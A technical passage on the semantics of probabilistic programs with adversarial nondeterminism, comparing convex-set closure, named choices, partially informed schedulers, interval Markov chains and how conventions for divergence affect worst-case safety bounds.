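Taken most literally, closure means that the adversary has a source of randomness. This suits a human attacker, who can use a random number generator, better than it suits an untested component. Some definitions limit how the scheduler may randomise. In Bernardo and colleagues' companion paper, a randomised scheduler can mix only transitions with the same action label. If tampering with pump 1 and tampering with pump 2 had different labels, and no random event came before the choice, the attacker couldn't mix them and the pump rule would hold.

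The adversary's randomness could also come from earlier events. A coin flip in the convex semantics can stand for a past random outcome that the adversary remembers but the program state no longer records. Real systems produce many such outcomes, including message delays and the last digits of a clock, and modellers usually leave them out. This is a good reason to prefer convex closure even if the adversary has no coin of its own.

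In imprecise probability, a convex set of distributions can represent ignorance rather than an adversary's coin flips. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses the example of Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and green has a probability between 0 and 2/3. Each is a plausible description of the urn, and none is favoured over the others. Strictly, closure adds too much even here, because 60 balls allow only 61 different probabilities for green. The upper probability of green is 2/3 with or without the added values.

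Closure can also add distributions that no fixed values of the unknowns could produce. In another of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. It reaches the goal with probability 0.36 if both success rates are 0.6 and 0.81 if both are 0.9. Averaging these two cases gives a 0.585 probability of reaching the goal and a 0.085 probability of never leaving the start. To produce this average, two fixed success rates would need a sum of 1.5 and a product of 0.585, but numbers with that sum have a product of at most 0.5625. The average describes success rates that rise and fall together from run to run. The worst-case probability of missing the goal is still 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

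### Is silent closure acceptable?

One complaint about closure is that a modeller who writes a choice between two options also gets every mixture of them, and nothing in the program text shows whether a coin exists. Suppose the danger is a manufacturing defect in one of the two pumps instead of an attacker, and nobody knows which pump has it. The other pump is perfectly reliable, so the rule that at least one pump has a failure probability of at most 0.1 is true, but the convex semantics still reports a violation.

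Defenders of closure can reply that it leaves every bound on a single event unchanged. If a property must hold for every distribution, adding distributions can only make it harder to satisfy, so a program that satisfies it with coins also satisfies it without them. A semantics without closure errs in the more dangerous direction, because it would accept the pump rule even when the attacker can flip a coin. For safety bounds, this reply seems stronger than the complaint.

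The reply doesn't apply to claims that a suitable scheduler exists. Gerlach and colleagues give a model in which some randomised scheduler reaches a target with probability within 0.1 of 1/2, but no deterministic one does. If the scheduler is a controller that can't randomise, the convex semantics would wrongly imply that a suitable controller exists.

When an unknown is fixed, as with the defective pump, an analyst can avoid the false alarm by checking the model once for each option and requiring every check to succeed. With k unknowns that have two options each, this can take 2ᵏ checks. The analyst must also specify which choices in the program refer to the same fixed fact.

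## What does the adversary know, and when are two unknowns the same?

Randomizing its choices doesn't help an adversary that wants to cause a single event, but information can. In the guessing program, the worst-case probability is 1/2 if the adversary guesses without seeing the coin and 1 if it sees the coin. The bound can also depend heavily on whether a model's two references to an unknown quantity concern one fact or two separate facts.

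### Two coins, four worst cases

Suppose a machine flips two coins and fails if they land differently. All anyone knows about each coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the biases are p and q, the coins differ with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

At least four situations fit this description, and each has its own worst case.

| Situation | Worst choice of biases | Probability that the coins differ |
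|---|---|---|
| One mint made both coins, and it makes only two kinds, with biases 0.1 and 0.9. Both coins are the same kind. | 0.1 for both, or 0.9 for both | 0.18 |
| One mint made both coins with the same bias, which can be anything in the range. | 0.5 for both | 0.5 |
| Two mints made the coins, each with a bias of its own. | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Someone picks the second coin after seeing how the first one landed. | 0.1 after heads, 0.9 after tails | 0.9 |

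If we flip a coin only once, a bias of 0.5 is the same as picking at random between a coin with bias 0.1 and one with bias 0.9. With two flips, the random pick sets the same extreme bias for both, so they usually agree. They differ with probability 0.18, compared with 0.5 when the bias is 0.5. This gap is easy to miss because it doesn't appear with a single flip.

Composing convex sets gives a bound of 0.9. The set for the second flip contains every bias from 0.1 to 0.9, and the composition rule allows a different choice from this set for each state the first flip can lead to. Choosing 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails makes the coins differ with probability 0.9, whatever the first bias was. This bound is sound in all four situations but tight only in the last. An adversary can reach it without randomising, so removing the convex closure wouldn't lower it.

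With more coins, the choice of situation matters more. Suppose the machine flips ten coins and fails only if the results alternate. If all ten share one unknown bias, the worst-case failure probability is 2·(1/4)⁵, or about 0.002. If each has its own bias, fixed in advance, it is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.35. If an adversary picks each coin's bias after seeing the previous result, it is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A regulator who allows a failure probability of at most 0.01 would approve the machine only if the coins share a bias.

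### Why unnamed unknowns conflict with ordinary rewriting

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, start from two properties that programmers take for granted:

- **Commutativity.** Two lines can trade places if neither uses the other's variable. Liell-Cock and Staton also require that deleting a line whose result is unused makes no difference.
- **Hoisting.** If both branches of an if-statement start with the same command, and the test doesn't depend on it, the command can move in front of the if-statement.

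Unnamed choices can't have both properties without merging programs that ought to differ. Liell-Cock and Staton's example has three outcomes: red, green and blue. In the program with one unknown, x is an unknown true or false. If x is true, the outcome is red, and otherwise a fair coin decides between green and blue. In the program with two unknowns, the fair coin comes first. After heads, x decides between red and green, and after tails, a separate unknown y decides between red and blue. The program with two unknowns can end in red or blue with probability 1/2 each. The other program can't, but the two properties turn it into the program with two unknowns:

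1. Move the line that draws x to after the coin flip, by commutativity.
2. Move it into both branches, by hoisting in reverse.
3. In the tails branch, rename x to y. This is harmless because the name of a variable inside a branch is arbitrary.
4. Add an unused draw of the other variable to each branch.
5. Move both draws back to the front.

After the second step, the text contains two draws, and nothing in it records that they refer to the same unknown.

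The conflict gets worse if the order in which we list a choice's two options also makes no difference. Using the notation for probabilistic and nondeterministic choice from the section on plain sets, we then get

A ∪ B = (A ∪ B) ⊕½ (A ∪ B) = (A ∪ B) ⊕½ (B ∪ A) = (A ⊕½ B) ∪ (B ⊕½ A) = A ⊕½ B.

The third equality uses commutativity, and the others only reorder options or merge identical ones. Together they turn the adversary's choice into a fair coin flip. A semantics with all these laws would give 1/2 for the guessing program even when the adversary sees the coin, which is unsound. Convex sets avoid this by giving up commutativity. Indexed valuations also give it up, even though they remember every path.

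### Named choices

Liell-Cock and Staton keep both properties by giving each unknown a name. A valuation assigns true or false to every name in a program, so a program with k names has 2ᵏ valuations. The program's meaning is a function that maps each valuation to an ordinary probability distribution. The worst-case probability of catastrophe is the largest probability that any of these distributions assigns to it. The weighted averages of the distributions form a convex set.

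Suppose a program t with names A runs first, and a program h with names B runs next, where A and B have no name in common. For a valuation v of A and a valuation w of B, the probability of a final outcome y is

Σ t(v)(x) · h(x, w)(y), summed over the intermediate states x.

In the named composition, the same valuation w applies to every state x. Composing convex sets instead allows a separate valuation w_x for each x. The adversary can still use the same valuation for every state, so the convex-set result contains every distribution from the named composition. Liell-Cock and Staton prove this inclusion, which means naming the choices can tighten bounds but never loosen them.

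In the two-coin example, let the name a determine whether the first coin's bias is 0.1 or 0.9, and let b do the same for the second. The coins differ with probability 0.18 in two of the four valuations and 0.82 in the other two, so the bound is 0.82. Under convex-set composition, the choice for the second coin can depend on the first result. This gives eight deterministic plans, and under the worst one the coins differ with probability 0.9.

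The effect on the guessing program is larger. If a is the name of the guess y, the fair coin x matches y with probability 1/2 for either value of a, whichever line comes first. The bound for the flip-first program therefore falls from 1 to 1/2. To model an adversary who can see the coin, we use one name for the guess after heads and another for the guess after tails. The four valuations are then the four deterministic schedulers from the report's first table, and the bound returns to 1. With named choices, we specify what the adversary knows in the program text. This can require many names, since an adversary who has seen ten coin flips needs 1,024 for its next choice.

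In the three-colour example, naming narrows the set of distributions but doesn't change the probability bounds of any single event. With one name, the extreme distributions are certain red and an even split between green and blue. With two names, there are also even splits between red and green and between red and blue. In both cases, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of green and blue each range from 0 to 1/2. The bounds for each pair of colours follow by subtraction from 1. Naming can, however, change the bounds on an expected score. In their 2026 paper, which implements the theory as a Haskell library, Liell-Cock and Staton give red a score of 0, green 10 and blue −10. The expected score is 0 with one name but can be anything from −5 to 5 with two.

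The narrower set can also lower the bound on a later event. Apart from their labels, the two colour programs are Lopez and Simpson's pair, whose bounds are the same until a further command runs. After that command, recording that both branches depend on one unknown lowers the bound from 5/8 to 9/16.

### Can a tool forget the names?

Names make programs with the same convex set unequal. For example, "return a" and "return the opposite of a" are unequal, though both yield every probability from 0 to 1. A second theorem by Liell-Cock and Staton shows that we cannot simplify the semantics by treating such programs as equal, because any further equation would either equate programs with different convex sets or break the rules for combining programs.

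The proof puts each program inside the same larger program, which flips a fair coin. The larger program returns the inner program's outcome after heads and the valuation after tails. For any given valuation, these two results are equal if the inner program is "return a" and opposite if it is "return the opposite of a", so the two convex sets differ. In general, the tails half of each extreme distribution identifies its valuation, and doubling the probabilities in the heads half gives the original program's distribution for that valuation. A tool therefore can't replace a component with its convex set if another component depends on the same unknowns.

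It is harder to say what using one name twice in the same run means. Liell-Cock and Staton note that the second draw could reuse the first result or draw again with the same unknown bias. In the two-coin example, one interpretation gives 0.18 and the other gives 0.5. Their library rejects programs that join two parts with a name in common, so the programmer has to change the name in one part or draw once and store the result.

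Storing the chosen bias and reusing it can still give a wrong bound. The library's command for a coin with an unknown bias picks one end of the interval and flips a coin with that bias. This gives the right bound for two separate coins because the probability that they differ is linear in each bias, so the worst case is at the ends. If a program stores one pick and uses it for both flips, it calculates a bound of 0.18, which is unsound if the shared bias could be 0.5. Adding 0.5 as a third option fixes this example, but in other models a finite list of biases can miss the worst one.

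The theory covers programs with finitely many outcomes and no loops. A loop with a new unknown in every round would need an unlimited supply of names, and Liell-Cock and Staton leave this case open. In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) represent a program with k named choices as a list of 2ᵏ matrices of probabilities, from which the adversary picks one to run. They give a complete set of equations for such programs, so if two programs have the same meaning, one can prove them equal by rewriting diagrams.

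### Choosing a rule before seeing the state

We can also limit the adversary's information without naming anything. Convex-set semantics gives each starting state its own set of distributions, so the adversary chooses after seeing the state. We can instead give the program a set of rules, each of which maps every state to a distribution, and let the adversary choose a rule before seeing the state. *A Denotational Semantics for Low-Level Probabilistic Programs with Nondeterminism* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2019) presents a framework that supports both kinds of choice.

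In its simplest form, the approach that puts nondeterminism first allows only two rules for the guess, "always true" and "always false". The bound for the guessing program is then 1/2 in either order, and the bound for the two coins is 0.82. The semantics must also specify which averages of rules it includes. Averages whose weights are the same in every state do not change the bounds. If the weights can depend on the state, an average can follow "always true" when the coin is true and "always false" when it is false. This gives the rule "copy x", which brings the guessing program's bound back to 1.

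This approach violates hoisting, because moving the same guess out of both branches of an if-statement can change which rules the adversary has. If we write the guess once after the flip, the adversary has two rules. If we write it in both branches of "if x then … else …", the adversary picks a rule for each branch, so "copy x" is available again. Liell-Cock and Staton examine a closely related semantics that drops the names but still requires one choice to work for every state. They find that it violates hoisting, whereas convex sets violate commutativity, and suggest that it could still be useful for combining models that don't need general if-statements.

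The noDice language, a recent extension of the probabilistic language Dice, adds a nondeterministic coin flip without a name. According to the SPLASH conference programme (2026), noDice handles loop-free programs by building a Markov decision process whose schedulers correspond to the program's distributions. Liell-Cock and Staton observe that an unnamed choice has to be local, so commutativity fails. The position of a choice then partly determines which parts of the program share the same unknown. A programmer who wants one unknown to affect both branches of a conditional makes the choice before the test. However, if a component makes an unnamed choice internally, every call to that component introduces a new unknown.

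### Adversaries who see only part of the state

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone named choices, because a protocol's random secrets are useless against a scheduler that can see them. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) compares two processes that receive a number and then accept or reject it. The first receives the number and then flips a private fair coin to decide whether to accept only 0 or only 1. The second flips the coin before receiving the number. If the environment offers both numbers and the scheduler decides which one arrives, the greatest probability of acceptance is 1/2 for the first process. It is 1 for the second, because the scheduler can see the coin and send the matching number. If the coin is private, nobody outside should be able to tell the two processes apart.

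A scheduler with full information can even leak a secret it doesn't need for scheduling. In another of their examples, a receiver picks one of two senders at random and then broadcasts the same "ok" signal whichever it picked. Two attackers are listening. The scheduler can deliver the signal to one attacker if the first sender was picked and to the other if the second was, and the attackers' own signals then reveal the sender. Under the standard definition of a scheduler, this protocol therefore isn't anonymous, even though the "ok" signal contains no information about the sender.

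Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi solve this by writing the scheduler as a small program that selects the next step by its label and cannot distinguish steps with the same label. The modeller hides the coin's outcome from the scheduler by giving the steps after heads and the steps after tails the same labels. They prove that, under suitable conditions on the labels, moving a private random choice earlier leaves a process equivalent under testing. Hiding information therefore restores much of the freedom to reorder that names provide. The result excludes processes that can copy themselves without limit, because each copy could make its own random choice, whereas a choice made earlier would apply to every copy.

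Canetti and colleagues instead group the actions into tasks and fix the order of the tasks before the run. A second scheduler makes any remaining choices within a task, using only what the components have communicated to it.

Unrealistic schedulers also affect when one model can replace another. *Late Weak Bisimilarity for Markov Automata* (Eisentraut, Godskesen and colleagues, 2012) describes two programs that toss a coin. One announces "I am going to toss" and then draws a random number, while the other draws the number before making the announcement. A separate process guesses the result when it receives the announcement. With an all-seeing scheduler, the guess is always right if the number is drawn first, but right with probability at most 1/2 if the announcement comes first. If the guesser and the tosser are independent processes, this scheduler can't exist, because the tosser hasn't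 yet communicated anything about the number.

Eisentraut and colleagues therefore define a weaker equivalence under which the two tossers are equal. It preserves the probabilities of sequences of visible actions, even when other processes run in parallel, provided that the scheduler has only partial information about the state and each process makes its own choices from what it has observed. An analyst can use this equivalence to simplify a model only if the real adversary is limited in the same way.

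Models with continuous time raise the same issue about the future. In a stochastic automaton, clocks run out after random delays, and the standard semantics draws each delay when the clock starts. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two clocks whose delays are uniform between 0 and 1. The scheduler must pick one of two locations and reaches its target only if the matching clock runs out first. A scheduler that can see the drawn delays always succeeds, while one that can't see them succeeds with probability 1/2, because both clocks have the same distribution.

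The adversary's memory matters more when its information is limited. D'Argenio and colleagues note that schedulers without memory are enough to attain the worst-case probability of reaching a state in a Markov decision process. They are also enough for stochastic automata if the scheduler sees everything, including future delays, but not in the more realistic case where it can't see the delays. The guessing program shows why. Suppose the adversary sees the coin, but the coin is covered before the guess. An adversary that remembers what it saw always guesses right, while one that acts only on what it currently sees is right half the time. An analyst who hides part of the state and also assumes an adversary without memory can therefore get an unsound bound.

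The backward rules for expectation transformers give loose bounds when the adversary sees only part of the state, as we saw with the guessing program. To get a tight bound, we must average over the states the adversary can't tell apart before taking the maximum, which means comparing the adversary's whole plans.

### Unknowns that stay fixed and unknowns that change

Even when the adversary sees everything, an unknown probability can either stay the same for the whole run or change along the way. This question is usually studied in interval Markov chains, which give each transition a range of possible probabilities. Under the "once-and-for-all" semantics, the adversary picks a probability from each range before the run and keeps it. Under the "at-every-step" semantics, it can pick again on every visit to a state. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with One Clock and Initialised Clock-Dependent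 Probabilities* (2020) models changing probabilities as a Markov decision process, in which each of the adversary's actions is a distribution over next states that fits the ranges.

Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, prove that the two semantics give the same greatest and smallest probabilities of ever reaching a given set of states. The worst choice in a state puts as much probability as the ranges allow on the most dangerous next states. Without a deadline, how dangerous a state is doesn't depend on when the run reaches it, so the same choice is worst on every visit, and an adversary allowed to choose differently each time gains nothing by doing so.

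The agreement no longer holds when there is a deadline. For the machine with a slow and a fast mode, the worst case within ten rounds is higher if the adversary can switch to the fast mode near the end than if it has to keep one mode.

Liell-Cock and Staton's robot, which makes two attempts to move forward with success rates between 0.6 and 0.9, gives another comparison. Its greatest probability of missing the goal is the same under every reading of the unknowns, because the worst case always has two success rates of 0.6. The greatest probability of stopping at position 1, halfway to the goal and perhaps in the middle of a busy road, varies:

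| What the success rate can depend on | Greatest probability of stopping at position 1 |
|---|---|
| The attempt only | 0.48 |
| The position only | 0.49 |
| Both the attempt and the position | 0.60 |

If the rate can depend on both, the adversary sets it to 0.6 for the first attempt. If the robot has then moved into the road, the adversary uses 0.6 again to keep it there. If the robot hasn't moved, the adversary uses 0.9 to bring it into the road.

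The theorem by Bart and colleagues doesn't remove the gap in the two-coin example. In an interval Markov chain, the second flip starts from a different state depending on whether the first coin showed heads or tails, and each state has its own range. The bound is therefore 0.9 even if the adversary fixes every probability in advance. Researchers studying robust Markov decision processes, where a controller picks actions and an adversary picks the transition probabilities, call this independence between states rectangularity. Rectangularity justifies the backward calculation, which treats each state separately.

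With named choices, rectangularity means that no two states share a name. Suppose each state has one name and offers the adversary two options. A valuation then picks one option per state, so the valuations are exactly the memoryless deterministic schedulers. In a finite Markov decision process, some scheduler of this kind maximizes the probability of ever reaching a catastrophe, so named choices give the same bound on that probability as convex sets and expectation transformers.

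We can share an unknown between states with a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas containing variables. For two coins from one mint, the same variable p appears in both flips, so the results differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. According to Bart and colleagues, tools for these models first calculate such a formula and then search for the worst values, which limits them to a few variables.

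Bart and colleagues work with parametric interval chains, which combine the two ideas by allowing variables in the endpoints of the ranges. These chains suit unknowns that are similar but not identical. Suppose the mint is slightly inconsistent, so its coins all have biases between r − 0.025 and r + 0.025 for some unknown r. With this range for both flips, the worst case is about 0.525, slightly above 0.5, because the second bias can still depend on the first result within the range. Bart and colleagues prove that fixed and changing probabilities agree on reachability for these chains too.

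### Mistakes that make the bound unsound

Each method in this section tightens the bound by removing options from the adversary. If the real world allows those options, the bound is unsound. For example, an engineer might assume that two sensors share one unknown error rate because they are the same model, when they come from different production lines. In the two-coin example, this mistake gives a bound of 0.5 when the true worst case is 0.82.

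Giving the adversary too many options is the safer mistake. If one name is split into two, the adversary can still give both the same value, and an adversary who sees more can ignore the extra information, so both changes can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. A cautious modeller would therefore start with separate names and an adversary who sees everything, and remove options only for a specific reason, such as two readings coming from the same physical part.

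Assuming that an adversary is blind requires care because partial information is enough to break the bound. If the adversary in the guessing program gets a hint that is right 60% of the time, it can follow it and match the coin with probability 0.6, above the blind bound of 1/2. Hints can come from thread timing, as in the approximate counter that Tassarotti and Harper studied.

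## How should a run that never ends be counted?

An adversary may also be able to keep a program running forever, and such a run has no final state. We earlier calculated the worst-case probability of catastrophe as 1 minus the least probability of ending safely, which is correct only if every run ends. If some runs diverge (never end), this calculation can give a value far from the true worst-case probability.

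Suppose that in each round a scheduler can either idle or start a task that ends the run, in catastrophe with probability 0.01 and safely with probability 0.99. The greatest probability of ending in catastrophe is 0.01. But a scheduler that always idles never ends the run, so the least probability of ending safely is 0, and the greatest probability of not ending safely is 1. Both figures are correct, but the second includes runs that never end as well as those that end in catastrophe.

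An infinite run doesn't matter if its probability is 0. A program that stops with probability 1/2 in each round could run forever, but the chance that it is still running after n rounds is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0. *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) treats probability as a conserved resource, with a total of 1 split between the branches of the computation and nontermination. We can therefore add "diverges" to the list of outcomes and assign it the probability that remains after counting the final states.

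### Three ways to fill in the set

We can write each distribution in the example as the probabilities of catastrophe, a safe end and divergence, in that order. Idling forever is (0, 0, 1) and the task is (0.01, 0.99, 0). One distribution lies below another if moving probability from divergence to final states can turn the first into the second. Idling forever therefore lies below every distribution.

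Keimel and Plotkin develop three versions of the convex-set semantics, which differ in the distributions they add to a program's set.

An upper set, also called a Smyth set, contains everything that lies above any of its members. A program that is certain to diverge has the distribution (0, 0, 1). Every distribution lies above this one, so the program denotes all distributions, including certain catastrophe, and its bound is 1. If a program ends in catastrophe with probability 0.01, ends safely with probability 0.89 and diverges with probability 0.1, its upper set contains (0.11, 0.89, 0), so its bound is 0.11. In general, the bound from an upper set is the greatest probability of catastrophe or divergence, because all the probability of divergence can move to catastrophe.

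A lower set, or Hoare set, contains everything that lies below any of its members. Every lower set contains (0, 0, 1), so giving the scheduler the option to diverge doesn't change the set. The added distributions never make catastrophe more likely, so the bound is the greatest probability of ending in catastrophe, which is 0.01 for both programs. However, the least probability of ending safely is 0 for every program, even one that always ends safely.

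An order-convex set, or Plotkin set, contains every distribution that lies between two of its members. Making a set order-convex leaves the greatest probability of catastrophe and the least probability of a safe end unchanged, so we can still read off either bound. It can, however, add distributions that no scheduler produces. For example, (0.01, 0, 0.99) lies between idling and the task, and it describes a program that diverges exactly when the task would have ended safely. A real scheduler can't do this because it must choose whether to idle before the task's outcome is determined. Adding this distribution would distort an estimate of the proportion of terminating runs that end in catastrophe. That proportion is 0.01 for every real scheduler that has some chance of starting the task, and 1 for the added distribution.

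### How the conventions order programs and define loops

Each version also needs an order on programs, because it defines a loop as the limit of a sequence of approximating programs. The first always diverges, and each later one allows one more round of the loop before diverging.

With upper sets, one program is below another if its set contains the other's. The sequence starts with the set of all distributions, each round can remove some, and the loop's meaning is the set of distributions that are never removed. With lower sets, the order is reversed, so the sequence starts with only (0, 0, 1), each round can add distributions, and the loop's meaning is the set of all these distributions together with their limits. With order-convex sets, one program is below another if every distribution in the first program's set is below some distribution in the second's, and every distribution in the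 second's set is above some distribution in the first's.

Suppose the program that stops with probability 1/2 in each round always stops safely. After n rounds, its upper set contains the distributions in which a safe end has probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Its lower set contains those in which a safe end has probability at most 1 − 1/2ⁿ and no other outcome has positive probability. In the limit, the relevant greatest and least probabilities agree, and both conventions give a bound of 0 on the probability of an unsafe outcome.

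The conventions give different results for the scheduler that can idle. The upper sets never shrink, because the scheduler may have idled in every round so far, in which case the approximation allows any distribution. The lower sets gain the task's distribution in the first round and nothing after that.

| Convention | Order of the programs | Bound for "idle or run the task" |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | "Idle or run the task" equals "idle forever", and both are below "run the task" | 1 |
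| Lower | "Idle or run the task" equals "run the task", and both are above "idle forever" | 0.01 |
| Order-convex | "Idle forever" is below "idle or run the task", which is below "run the task" | 1 with divergence, 0.01 without |

### Divergence as an extra equation

The same three conventions arise from adding laws to the algebra of convex sets. Let D be a program that always diverges, and let ∪ be the scheduler's choice. Bonchi and colleagues compare the law A ∪ D = A, the law A ∪ D = D, and no extra law. They use D for a process that has stopped and can do nothing more, but the equations also fit a run that produces no final state. For programs with only one possible outcome besides D, they prove that the first law keeps only the greatest probability of that outcome, the second keeps only the least, and using neither keeps the interval between them.

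These laws lead to lower and upper sets because probabilistic choice distributes over the scheduler's choice. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination*, derive from A ∪ D = A that

A ⊕p B = (A ∪ D) ⊕p B = (A ⊕p B) ∪ (D ⊕p B).

Any program that runs A with some probability must therefore include a version that diverges instead of running A, which is what makes a set lower. If we instead assume that D ∪ B = D for every B, then

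A ⊕p D = A ⊕p (D ∪ B) = (A ⊕p D) ∪ (A ⊕p B),

so any program that diverges with some probability must include versions that do anything else instead, as upper sets do.

Laws that combine D with a probabilistic choice have stronger effects. Bonchi and colleagues note that A ⊕p D = A collapses the probabilities, so the value of p no longer matters when it is strictly between 0 and 1. The opposite law, A ⊕p D = D, is known as the black-hole law and treats a program with any chance of diverging as one that always diverges. Mio and colleagues prove that the black-hole law and A ∪ D = A together describe a semantics that deletes every distribution with a positive probability of divergence, unless that would leave the set empty.

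This semantics would be dangerous for safety bounds. Suppose a scheduler chooses between a task that always ends safely and one that ends in catastrophe with probability 0.999 and diverges with probability 0.001. The semantics deletes the second task because it can diverge, so the bound on the probability of catastrophe falls from 0.999 to 0. Mio and colleagues accept that the black-hole law doesn't suit every model and construct the lower-set semantics as an alternative without it.

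### Why Demonic Outcome Logic uses upper sets

Zilberstein and colleagues require their convex sets to be non-empty, closed under limits, and upper. They acknowledge that such a set can't distinguish a program that diverges from one that behaves erratically. But their logic is meant for proving that programs end. If a program ends with probability 1 under every scheduler, no distribution in its set has any probability of divergence to move to other outcomes, so making the set upper adds nothing.

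The convention affects what a bound in the logic means. The assertion ⌈safe⌉ ⊕0.99 ⊤, where ⊤ always holds, means that the program ends safely with probability at least 0.99 and may do anything otherwise, including diverge. The probability of catastrophe or divergence is therefore at most 0.01. The logic can't express that catastrophe alone has probability at most 0.01 when the program may run forever, because the set for such a program includes catastrophe with probability 1.

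Requiring the sets to contain their limits also rules out any basic command that is certain to end and lets the scheduler choose any whole number. Krzysztof Apt and Gordon Plotkin showed in 1986 that a semantics can't both determine whether programs end and allow such unlimited choices. A loop can still let the scheduler keep adding 1 until it decides to stop, but the scheduler might never stop, so the loop denotes all distributions.

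An analyst can try to avoid these complications by proving that the program ends with probability 1, since the conventions then give the same bound. In one of Zilberstein and colleagues' examples, a counter starts at 5 or less and the program ends when it reaches 0. In each round the counter falls by 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise an adversary resets it to any number from 1 to 5. Even if the adversary always picks 5, the program has at least a 1/32 chance of ending within the next five rounds, because five falls in a row are enough to bring the counter to 0. The chance that the program is still running after 5k rounds is therefore at most (31/32)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

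Their proof rule generalises this argument. It requires a whole number, such as the counter, that stays within fixed limits and has at least a fixed positive probability of falling in each round. *Proof rules for probabilistic loops* (Morgan, 1996) proves a similar rule and shows that it is complete for finite state spaces, so a suitable number exists whenever a loop with finitely many states is certain to end.

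### Total and liberal transformers

Expectation transformers face the same choice when they solve the equation for a loop. Let y be the least probability of ending safely in the idling example. Idling for a round leaves this probability unchanged, and the task gives 0.99, so

y = min(y, 0.99).

Every number from 0 to 0.99 solves this equation. The total transformer takes the least solution, 0, and the liberal transformer takes the greatest, 0.99. The only other difference between Morgan's definitions of the two is that a program that surely diverges has the value 0 under the total transformer and 1 under the liberal one.

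| Transformer | Least value of safety | 1 minus that value | What this bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | Catastrophe or divergence |
| Liberal | 0.99 | 0.01 | Ending in catastrophe |

We can also calculate the greatest probability z of ending in catastrophe directly, as the least solution of z = max(z, 0.01), which is again 0.01. The two methods agree because subtracting from 1 turns minima into maxima and greatest solutions into least ones. The backward rules given earlier for the worst-case probability take maxima and least solutions, so anyone who uses them has already chosen to ignore divergence.

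*Quantitative Separation Logic* (2018) and *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) explain the liberal value as the total value plus the probability of not terminating. This is correct for each scheduler separately, but we can't add the worst cases of the two parts. In the idling example, the lowest total value is 0 and the greatest probability of divergence is 1, so the sum is 1. Subtracting this from 1 would give a bound of 0 on the probability of catastrophe, although the task can end in catastrophe. The correct calculation adds the two parts for each scheduler, which gives 1 for idling and 0.99 for the task, and then takes the minimum.

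Liberal values also need an upper limit because, as *Weakest Preexpectation Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2020) points out, there is otherwise no value to assign to divergence. Probabilities are at most 1, but a cost in dollars may have no natural maximum. An analyst who wants to ignore divergence can then calculate the greatest expected cost with the total transformer, which counts a diverging run as costing 0.

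A proof with the liberal transformer shows partial correctness, and one with the total transformer shows total correctness. Claire Jones defined partial correctness for probabilistic programs in 1990, but did not include a scheduler's choices. McIver and Morgan added these choices in *Partial correctness for probabilistic demonic programs* (2001), which covers both kinds of correctness and relates the transformers to an operational model.

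One reason to keep both is that a proof about a loop can then be split in two. Morgan shows that if the liberal value of safety is at least I, and the program ends with probability at least T, then it ends safely with probability at least I + T − 1. For instance, if the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.01 and that of divergence is at most 0.02, the probability of either is at most 0.03. This bound is sound but, like other sums of separate bounds, can be loose.

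A single transformer can also do both jobs. Morgan and McIver's *Unifying wp and wlp* (1996) does this for programs without probabilities by allowing final states to have the values −1, 0 and 1. To apply the idea to the idling example, we always count divergence as 0 and calculate least expected values. If a safe end counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, idling gives the minimum, 0, so the total bound is 1. If a safe end counts as 0 and catastrophe as −1, the task gives the minimum, −0.01, so the liberal bound is 0.01. Keimel and Plotkin's transformers for order-convex sets keep the two kinds of information together by using intervals instead of single numbers.

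### When the program runs on after a catastrophe

Ignoring divergence can hide a catastrophe completely, even though it can also avoid false alarms. Suppose a program blows up a plant and then loops forever. The explosion is certain, but the program has no final state, so its greatest probability of ending in catastrophe is 0. The liberal value of safety is 1, so calculating the probability of catastrophe as 1 minus that value also gives 0.

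Switching to the total transformer gives 1, but it also gives 1 for a program that loops forever without doing damage. All three kinds of set assign the same meaning to the two programs because none of them contains information about what happens during a run.

Morgan's example of the martingale, a gambling strategy, shows how easily this can happen in a model that looks sensible. A gambler bets 1 on an even wager, doubles the bet after every loss, and stops after the first win with a profit of exactly 1. If the gambler can't afford the next bet, the program stays in its loop forever. With a starting capital of 1,000, this happens with probability 1/512, after nine losses in a row, which cost 511 and leave 489, too little for the next bet of 512. The liberal transformer gives a probability of 1 for making a profit, because the only runs that lose money never end. The total transformer gives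 511/512.

One remedy, which also worked for the gas release, is to make catastrophe end the run. In the gambling program, we can stop the loop as soon as the next bet exceeds the capital. Ruin is then a final state, and its probability is 1/512 under every convention. The program has to stop at the point where the catastrophe happens. If it only checks at the start of each round, it can get stuck in an inner loop after the catastrophe and never reach the check. Setting a flag isn't enough either, because a run that diverges after setting it never reaches a final state.

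Alternatively, we can leave the program unchanged and bound the probability of ever reaching a catastrophic state. To do this, we give every such state the value 1, as in the computation tree for the gas release. We must take the least solution, because the greatest would assign a catastrophe probability of 1 to a loop that does nothing.

### When is divergence itself a harm?

If a reactor's emergency cooling controller hangs, the reactor may overheat, so a bound that leaves out hangs would omit the main danger. When the model covers only the controller's code, the total transformer is the right choice because it counts every hang as a failure.

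A more informative model also includes the reactor. Suppose its temperature rises in every minute without cooling, whether or not the controller is responding. A hang then leads to a meltdown state, so the bound on reaching that state includes the hang. If the controller hangs when the reactor is already cold, no meltdown follows and the bound doesn't increase. The model must let the temperature keep changing while the controller is stuck. If the temperature changes only when the controller finishes a step, a hang freezes it and the model never reaches the meltdown state.

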